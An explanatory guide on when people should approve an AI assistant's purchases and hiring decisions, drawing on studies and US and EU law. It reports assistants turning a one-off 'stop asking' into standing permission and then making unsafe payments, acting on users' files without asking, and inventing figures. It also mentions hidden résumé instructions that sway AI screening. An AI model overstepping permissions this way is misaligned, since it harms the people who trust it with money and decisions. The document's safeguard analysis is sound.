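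Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It acknowledges other possible reasons, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of steps alone.

People may also stop reviewing because they are fed up with prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI assistants and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the assistant acted without a prompt, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

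Anthropic warns against requiring people to approve every action, because this causes friction without necessarily improving safety. That is reasonable advice for software, which people can usually test before release. But Anthropic notes that checking an assistant's work in finance may take much more effort. Monitoring also can't replace prior approval when a bank transfer may go through before anyone can react.

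### When "just do it" becomes a standing permission

An approver who is tired of questions may tell the assistant to stop asking and go ahead. They probably mean only the current job, but an assistant that keeps notes between sessions may apply the instruction to everything.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues tested this in November in *The Memory Trap* (2026). They gave AI models small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model could then write a note for later sessions. The researchers rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the original instruction.

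They then gave the assistants simulated tasks with much higher stakes, each with a problem that a question or a further check would have revealed. In one, a user asked the assistant to put through a month-end payment setup that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem and didn't go ahead in all ten runs where it had no note from an earlier session. When it had a note that the user didn't want to confirm actions, it went ahead in all ten. That note came from a chore in which the user had let it delete some test results.

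On the high-stakes tasks, notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1 per cent to between 66 and 81 per cent, depending on the type of task. The effect varied a lot between models. On tasks where the assistant should have asked the user, the rate with notes was about 39 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Telling the assistant to prioritise speed on a chore also led to unsafe actions later.

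Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the results don't show how often it happens in real offices. Five of the six models they tested came from Anthropic. Still, the payment example is close to what the firm's assistant does, and the failure in it happened without anyone tricking the assistant.

Reading the assistant's notes isn't enough to prevent the problem. Notes that the researchers rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions nearly as often as the broadest ones (79 per cent compared with 86 per cent). The firm's payment software is a better safeguard because it blocks unapproved payments no matter what the assistant remembers. An approver who doesn't want further questions should also say where the permission ends: "Buy these ten chairs from Hartley for up to $1,620. This applies only to today's order."

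Liang and colleagues suggest that assistants store a permission together with the task, the occasion and the person who gave it, and ask again before relying on it for something irreversible. The owner can test this by giving the assistant a dummy $900 order the week after somebody tells it to stop asking.

### Better questions and better checks

Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't guarantee better decisions, even if it reduces approval fatigue. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

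Some participants had to approve or reject each action, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things. Those who set rules answered 10.9 questions on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on each action.

The rules left most decisions for later, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. They felt as much in control as everyone else. Yan can't say why they approved more, and no real money was involved, but the study is a reason not to use "ask me" to put off a decision. If the owner never wants travel extras that nobody requested, the assistant's instructions should forbid them.

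*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision about a whole plan instead of a decision at each step. Suppose the firm needs twelve items for a meeting room, at an average of $700 each. The assistant could show the finance manager one plan for $8,400, with the sellers and a maximum price for each item. Answering twelve separate questions would cost $24, while spending ten minutes on the plan would cost $10, and the finance manager would be more likely to notice an unnecessary item, such as a second projector. The drawback is that one careless approval would cover the full $8,400. Approving the plan also gives the assistant standing permission to buy the items on it, so the firm's rules about price rises and purchases it can't return still apply.

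The wording of a request also affects what people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an assistant's proposals, some of them involving procurement. Half the proposals broke the user's instructions. People approved 55 per cent of those when the request gave only a short description of the next step, and 24 per cent when it also restated the user's original limits and stated the combined effect of the assistant's actions.

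With the fuller request, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 28 cents, so if the firm's approvers improved as much as the volunteers did, the fuller request would pay for itself on purchases above about $46. This estimate doesn't account for the drop in approvals of good proposals, from 92 to 86 per cent. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They also found that much of the improvement came from showing people more information, and they couldn't be sure that their way of organising it helped. The firm could add a line such as "You set a furniture budget of $5,000, and this order would bring the total to $5,400."

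Automatic checks, such as comparing account numbers or looking for duplicate invoices, should run before a person reviews the request. If they removed three quarters of the assistant's mistakes, the error rate among the remaining requests would fall from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If approvers catch half the mistakes they see, a mistake would then have to cost $800, up from $200, for asking a person to break even. Approvers may assume the software has checked everything, so the request should state which details the software checked and leave the rest to the approver.

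The firm requires a second approver for purchases of $10,000 or more, which is worthwhile even if neither approver is very attentive. If each caught 13.6 per cent of mistakes independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent, and the second would save about $700 a year for $20 worth of time. But three quarters of the mistakes would still get through, so adding another signature doesn't make up for poor reading. The software should hide each approver's answer until both have replied, so the second can't copy the first.

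For these purchases, the owner could also write down what the firm needs and a fair price before opening the assistant's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system's advice when they had to decide before seeing it, but also liked that arrangement less. Doing this ten times a year is probably tolerable, but an office manager who had to do it for every order of pens would soon start writing careless answers.

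### Testing the approvers

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant wrong requests, as Anthropic did. The owner could add 20 a year to the firm's 600 genuine ones. One might have a changed account number, and another might ask for twelve chairs when the design team wanted ten. The payment software would need to block the planted requests even if somebody approves them.

Twenty planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches them. If an approver catches ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. If they catch only three, it is very likely below 40 per cent, and the firm has a problem. Answering the planted requests would cost $40 in time, and preparing them, at 15 minutes each, would cost another $300. The owner sees about ten requests a year, and one or two planted cases would be too few to estimate the owner's rate.

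Planted cases may also keep approvers more alert, since about one request in 19 would be wrong instead of one in 50. But the effect of a single case may not last. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects had come in between. These numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall improvement after an obvious failure. The owner should spread the tests over the year rather than rely on one alarming example.

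Approvers should know that the tests exist, and the owner shouldn't punish people for failing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overruling a machine doesn't harm their careers. Praising the office manager for clearing the queue quickly encourages them to approve everything.

### Sampling payments after the fact

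Nobody reviews the 2,400 purchases under $200 before the assistant pays, so the firm needs to check some of them afterwards. Suppose the software picks 300 at random over a year, about six a week, and the finance manager compares each with the original request, the delivery and the payment. At five minutes each, these checks cost $1,500, while asking someone to confirm all 2,400 beforehand would cost $4,800.

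Suppose the finance manager finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a payment is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An error rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For any large clean sample, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit. If 100 payments contain no mistakes, the firm can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent.

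| Mistakes found in 300 payments | Best estimate of the error rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

These limits hold only if the sample is random and the finance manager spots every mistake in it. If the finance manager misses half the mistakes, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. Even a rate just under 1 per cent could mean 24 wrong purchases a year. A random sample will also usually miss a rare disaster, so the firm still needs its daily cap on the assistant's spending.

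### When to widen or narrow a permission

A clean sample of 300 is a good reason to try a higher limit. With a 1 per cent error rate and approvers who catch half the mistakes, the break-even loss is $400. But the sample covered only purchases under $200, and the assistant may do worse on larger ones. The owner should start with one familiar kind of purchase, such as paper and toner from the usual stationer, and have the finance manager check every order between $200 and $400 for the first three months.

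A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the assistant made no mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If the office manager has approved the last 200 requests, the owner should check how the manager did on the planted cases before drawing that conclusion.

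A low catch rate can also mislead the owner. It raises the limit in the break-even formula, because there is little point in asking an approver who misses nearly every mistake. But the assistant is no more reliable, and the firm would still lose money on the mistakes that get through. Before raising the limit, the owner should try to improve the requests, add automatic checks or choose a different approver.

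The owner should narrow the permission if the sample contains eleven or more mistakes, because an assistant with a true error rate of 2 per cent would make that many less than 5 per cent of the time. Eleven mistakes suggest a rate of about 3.7 per cent, which would lower the limit to about $110 if approvers catch half the mistakes. If most of the mistakes involve one supplier or one kind of purchase, the owner can require approval for that group and leave the rest of the permission unchanged.

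The owner should act on some results without waiting for a sample. If the assistant makes a payment outside its permission, even for $15, the owner should suspend the permission until somebody has found the cause, because a spending limit offers little protection if the assistant can bypass it. The owner should also restore the original $200 limit when the provider replaces the model or the firm gives the assistant a new tool. Models differed so much in the memory experiments that a good record with one is weak evidence about the next.

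## Approving hiring decisions

Under the firm's authority matrix, the owner must approve every job offer, whatever the amount. This gives the owner control over who joins the firm, but by the time an offer reaches them, someone else or the AI assistant has already rejected nearly every applicant.

### How a hire differs from a purchase

Suppose the firm wants to hire a junior designer at $55,000 a year. Payroll taxes, insurance and equipment bring the cost to $66,000 a year, more than twice the average of the firm's ten largest purchases. If the designer stays for three years, the firm will spend $198,000. The firm can return ten chairs for an $80 collection fee, but if it dismisses a designer, it loses what it spent on training, has to start the search again and may face a legal claim.

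Applicants also have rights that suppliers don't. At a firm of this size, US federal law forbids rejecting an applicant because of race, sex, religion, disability or being 40 or older, among other grounds. A hiring rule can also be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate, when it excludes one group much more than others and isn't necessary for the job. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*.

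Mistakes in hiring are also harder to see than mistakes in purchasing. A firm that orders the wrong chair can see the mistake when the chair arrives, but if it wrongly rejects a good designer, the designer goes to work somewhere else and the firm never finds out. The owner therefore can't measure the quality of the screening by looking at the people the firm hired, so somebody has to go back and read the rejected applications.

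### Where approval can sit

Hiring one person involves at least seven decisions. At the firm, the design lead knows the most about the work, and the owner is responsible for the money.

| Step | Who decides | What the AI assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the post | Owner, once the finance manager confirms the money | Draft the job description and add up the yearly cost |
| Fixing pay | Owner, who sets a range before anyone applies | Look up what similar jobs pay |
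| Screening out | Design lead, using written requirements | Sort applications and show which requirement each one seems to miss |
| Shortlisting | Design lead, with the office manager as second reader | Summarise applications, with a link to the passage behind each claim |
| Choosing | Design lead recommends, owner approves | Book interviews and type up notes |
| Offering | Owner | Draft the letter, and send it after the owner's confirmation |
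| Signing | Owner | Check that the contract matches the offer |

Deciding to open a post deserves as much thought as making the offer. Once 200 people have applied and the design team has been promised help, the owner will find it hard to conclude that the firm never needed a designer. Setting the pay range early keeps pay from depending on who bargains best. It also gives the assistant a figure to quote, so it has no reason to invent one, as Claudius did in Project Vend.

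The written requirements need approval too, because approving a requirement in effect approves rejecting everyone who doesn't meet it. "Five years' experience with our design software" might rule out sixty applicants at once, including someone who has spent ten years with a nearly identical program. The assistant doesn't need permission to ask an applicant for a missing portfolio, but the design lead should decide whom to reject. The assistant can then send the rejection letters.

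Like an order, an offer needs confirmation of its exact terms, and needs it again if the candidate negotiates another $3,000. The design lead shouldn't say "the job's yours" before the owner has approved the offer, because the candidate may reasonably believe it and resign from another job, and in some states could then claim compensation from the firm.

### One vacancy with 200 applicants

Suppose the firm ignores the table, lets the assistant handle the early steps and asks the owner to approve only the final offer.

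| Stage | Rejected | Still in the running | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the requirements | 140 | 60 | AI assistant |
| Ranking for interview | 52 | 8 | AI assistant |
| Interviews | 7 | 1 | Design lead |
| Offer | 0 | 1 | Owner |

The owner has seen one of the 200 applications, and the assistant has rejected 192 applicants without anyone reviewing those decisions. Even if the owner caught every bad offer, that would not correct any mistaken rejections.

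Suppose 20 of the 200 candidates would have done the job well, and the assistant wrongly rejected six of them when checking the requirements. The process would still look like a success, because the design lead met some good candidates and the owner approved one.

Reading all 192 rejections, at three minutes each and $60 an hour, would cost $576, less than 1 per cent of the designer's first-year cost. If the best of the lost candidates would have been worth $5,000 a year more to the firm for three years, about a 4 per cent chance of finding that person would justify the cost.

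A larger employer may have to check only a sample of rejections. If 1,400 of 2,000 applicants were rejected at the requirements stage, reading all the rejected applications would take 70 hours. Reading a random 60 would take three hours, and if 5 per cent of the rejections were wrong, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If the reader finds one, they should identify the requirement that caused it and reread the applications of everyone who failed that requirement.

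The firm should also compare pass rates across groups of applicants, such as men and women. Suppose 36 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women pass the requirements check. The women's pass rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below the four-fifths that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. With numbers this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about 6 times in 100, so it isn't proof of bias, but it is a good reason to look at which requirement the women failed. Applicants can give their sex and race on a voluntary form that the people choosing whom to hire never see.

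### What happens when managers overrule a test

If a person reviews the assistant's verdicts, the person will sometimes be wrong as well. As in the purchasing formula, q is the error rate, c the catch rate and r the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

q × c > (1 − q) × r

If an assistant screens 200 applicants with a 10 per cent error rate, it misjudges 20 of them. A reviewer who corrects half of those mistakes fixes 10. If the same reviewer also overturns 5 per cent of the 180 correct decisions, that adds 9 new mistakes, so the review reduces the total by only one. If the reviewer overturns 10 per cent of them, that adds 18 mistakes, and the firm would have done better without the review.

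*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) looked for this problem at 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating and hire whomever they liked. New employees stayed about 25 per cent longer after the companies introduced the test, so the ratings contained useful information.

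Managers still often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of either. The paper calls these exceptions. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, they made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made on average. A manager might make an exception for a good reason, such as an impressive interview, or for a bad one, such as a shared hobby. The paper's model describes what a manager gets from hiring someone as

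U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the person's value to the company, b is whatever else the manager likes about them, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. Managers make more exceptions when they know more about a, and also when k is higher. Counting exceptions therefore can't separate good judgement from bias, but the results can. If managers overruled the test only because they knew better, the ones who did it most should have ended up with the best staff.

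Managers who made more exceptions, hiring applicants over others with better test ratings, ended up with worse hires. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time than those hired by other managers at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues also compared red (lowest-rated) applicants hired as exceptions with green and yellow applicants whom the manager passed over and hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and the yellows about 12 per cent longer. The researchers found no sign that the exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

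The researchers didn't assign managers at random to follow or ignore the test, and they couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants turning down offers. The result held when they tried to allow for this, for instance by looking only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job. But the managers mostly didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work involved no teamwork. A design lead who will sit next to the new designer has more useful knowledge and a stronger reason to choose well than those managers had. The firm also hires too few people to tell whether its own design lead's exceptions turn out well.

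The design lead should be free to reinstate a candidate the assistant rejected, since the worst likely result is an extra interview. Overruling the assistant to drop a candidate who met every requirement can do more harm, because nobody may ever look at that application again, so the design lead should write down a job-related reason for it.

### What happens when people follow a biased recommendation

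Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too readily. In an experiment described by the University of Washington (2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, and the researchers controlled how strongly it favoured one race.

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without recommendations, but when the system made recommendations, their choices closely followed them, whichever group it favoured. They followed even severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time, according to HR Dive. The reviewers were supposed to remove the software's bias, but they adopted it instead.

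HR Dive also reports that bias fell by 13 per cent among people who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. The reduction is useful, but most of the bias remained.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave hiring or lending decisions to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each received recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that its designers had made fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues.

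That rate is much lower than 90 per cent, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare the figures directly. The lower rate isn't reassuring either, because the professionals weren't rejecting the discriminatory advice in particular. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias, and people's own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI system as without one. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

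These studies count against the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the software's ranking and then approves it. The reviewer may add mistakes by overruling good advice or leave mistakes in by accepting bad advice, and no level of trust avoids both. The firm can change the order so that the reviewer decides before seeing the software's advice. The assistant could mix the applications it would reject with the ones it would keep and hide its verdicts. The design lead would decide on each application, then see where the assistant disagreed, and the office manager would read only the disputed applications.

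Neither experiment tested this, but it should help because the Washington participants chose evenly when they saw no recommendation. It won't remove the design lead's own biases. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who studied the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted selection at the Danish job site Jobindex, say that real comparisons of the three are still scarce.

### AI interviews with human decisions

The best results so far come from using AI to collect information and leaving people to judge it. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first screen were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then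 decided.

The company received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them. The main comparison covers the 53,660 that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | – | 18% more likely |
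| Stayed at least a month | – | 17% more likely |
| Covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would go worse. Among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that AI-interviewed applicants didn't get more offers just because recruiters had become more lenient, although recruiters did give them higher scores than people they had interviewed themselves. Recruiters also gave the interview less weight in their decisions and the language test more.

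The 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of those hired had performance records. After finishing the study, Jabarian, one of its two economists, took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so some of the human work moved from asking questions to judging answers.

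*Better Together* (2025) describes experiments in which some recruiters received a report on each applicant's AI interview. Compared with recruiters who had no reports, they chose people whose résumés were weaker but whose skills the AI had rated higher. However, only about a quarter of the people invited completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. At that rate, if the firm invited the 60 designers who met its requirements, 45 would drop out without anyone having rejected them. The firm should track how many people drop out and offer them a conversation with a person instead.

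Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on recruitment AI and found none that established it was safe to leave the final hiring decision to an AI system. They chose the works to show a range of systems, so they may have missed a relevant study. They also describe tests in which applicants influenced an AI's screening by hiding instructions to it in a résumé. A person reading the résumé may not notice the hidden text, so the firm's software should remove it before the assistant reads the document.

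Human review may be worth having even if it doesn't improve the decision. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI rejection. The danger is that a firm can get this benefit even if the review has no effect on its decisions.

### AI systems that have hired people

At least one company has let AI systems hire staff. Andon Labs, which ran the Project Vend shop with Anthropic, later set up a café and a shop with AI managers. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead AI agent posted a barista job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all without a human decision-maker.

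Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, has an AI manager called Luna, which received a $100,000 budget and a credit card. Moneywise reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed candidates with its camera off and hired two people. One of them, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI scams. Both work full-time, and their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna could hardly be the employer, because an AI system can't be sued for unpaid wages.

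Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $83,000 a year in wages alone. A company with a similar rule should therefore treat a job offer as one of the largest purchases its assistant can make.

These trials show that an AI system can carry out every step of hiring. We can't tell whether it chose well, because it made only a handful of hires and nobody knows what became of the people it turned down.

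### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises the decision, or the decision is necessary to make a contract. When an employer relies on the consent or contract exception, the applicant can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

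European regulators accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automatic shortlisting. A firm with 200 applications would struggle to make that argument. The regulators don't count it as human involvement when a person routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

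The EU's highest court widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The case was about loans, but the reasoning could easily apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants. If the design lead interviews the eight highest scorers and never looks at anyone else, the score in practice determines who gets an interview.

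The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and adds duties for it. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The software must let them understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. An amending law postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

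In a Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, which casts doubt on relying on human checks. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore argues for going beyond them. An employer that meets the Act's oversight duties should still test the software for bias, because its reviewers probably won't notice when the advice is biased.

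### California and New York City

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains, but the Act doesn't cover hiring. If employers rely "primarily" on such a system (the law doesn't define the term), a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

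National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software flags an employee for chronic absence, but a reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that they were on protected leave. Rereading the timecards would only have confirmed the absences. The law lets a reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, but the example shows why a careful reviewer would also check other records.

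Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and nearly every other employment decision, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom called the bill overly broad and pointed to forthcoming privacy rules that partly covered the same ground.

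Those privacy rules do cover hiring. From 1 January 2027, businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about hiring, pay or dismissal must give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules mostly apply to businesses with revenue above roughly $27 million, so they probably wouldn't cover the firm.

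Separate California civil rights rules, in effect since October 2025, cover much smaller employers. They confirm that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Whether an employer tested its tool for bias can count for or against the employer in court.

New York City instead bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing this rule, Local Law 144, in July 2023. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as the firm did with its 100 men and 100 women, but not by age or disability.

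The law sets no minimum score and no requirements for the human reviewer. It also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a person's conclusion. An employer can therefore claim that it needs no audit because its recruiters weigh everything, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

| Law | What the human reviewer must do |
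|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence over the decision, and hear the applicant's objections where an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Have the training and authority to question the output, and be able to disregard it |
| California's SB 947, from 1 July 2027 (discipline and dismissal only) | Corroborate the output, and reject it if that fails |
| California's privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Understand the output, weigh other information and be able to change the decision, if the employer wants to avoid the extra duties |
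| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nothing |

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case on these tools depends on who made the decision. Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, discriminated by race, age and disability. They later added a claim of sex discrimination. In 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants.

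In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over bring their age claim together. Anyone who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement from the applicants' lawyers. In June 2026, she let claims under California law go ahead because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In September, the applicants asked to represent much larger classes, covering race, sex and disability as well as age.

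On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes, which it says would include millions of people, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group.

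No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated, and the case so far creates no new duty for a human reviewer. But if Workday successfully argues that its customers made the decisions, those customers may have to show how they made them. The firm should therefore record, for each of its 200 applicants, whether the assistant scored them, which requirement they failed, who read the application and who rejected it. The last two entries would be blank for the 192 people in the worked example.
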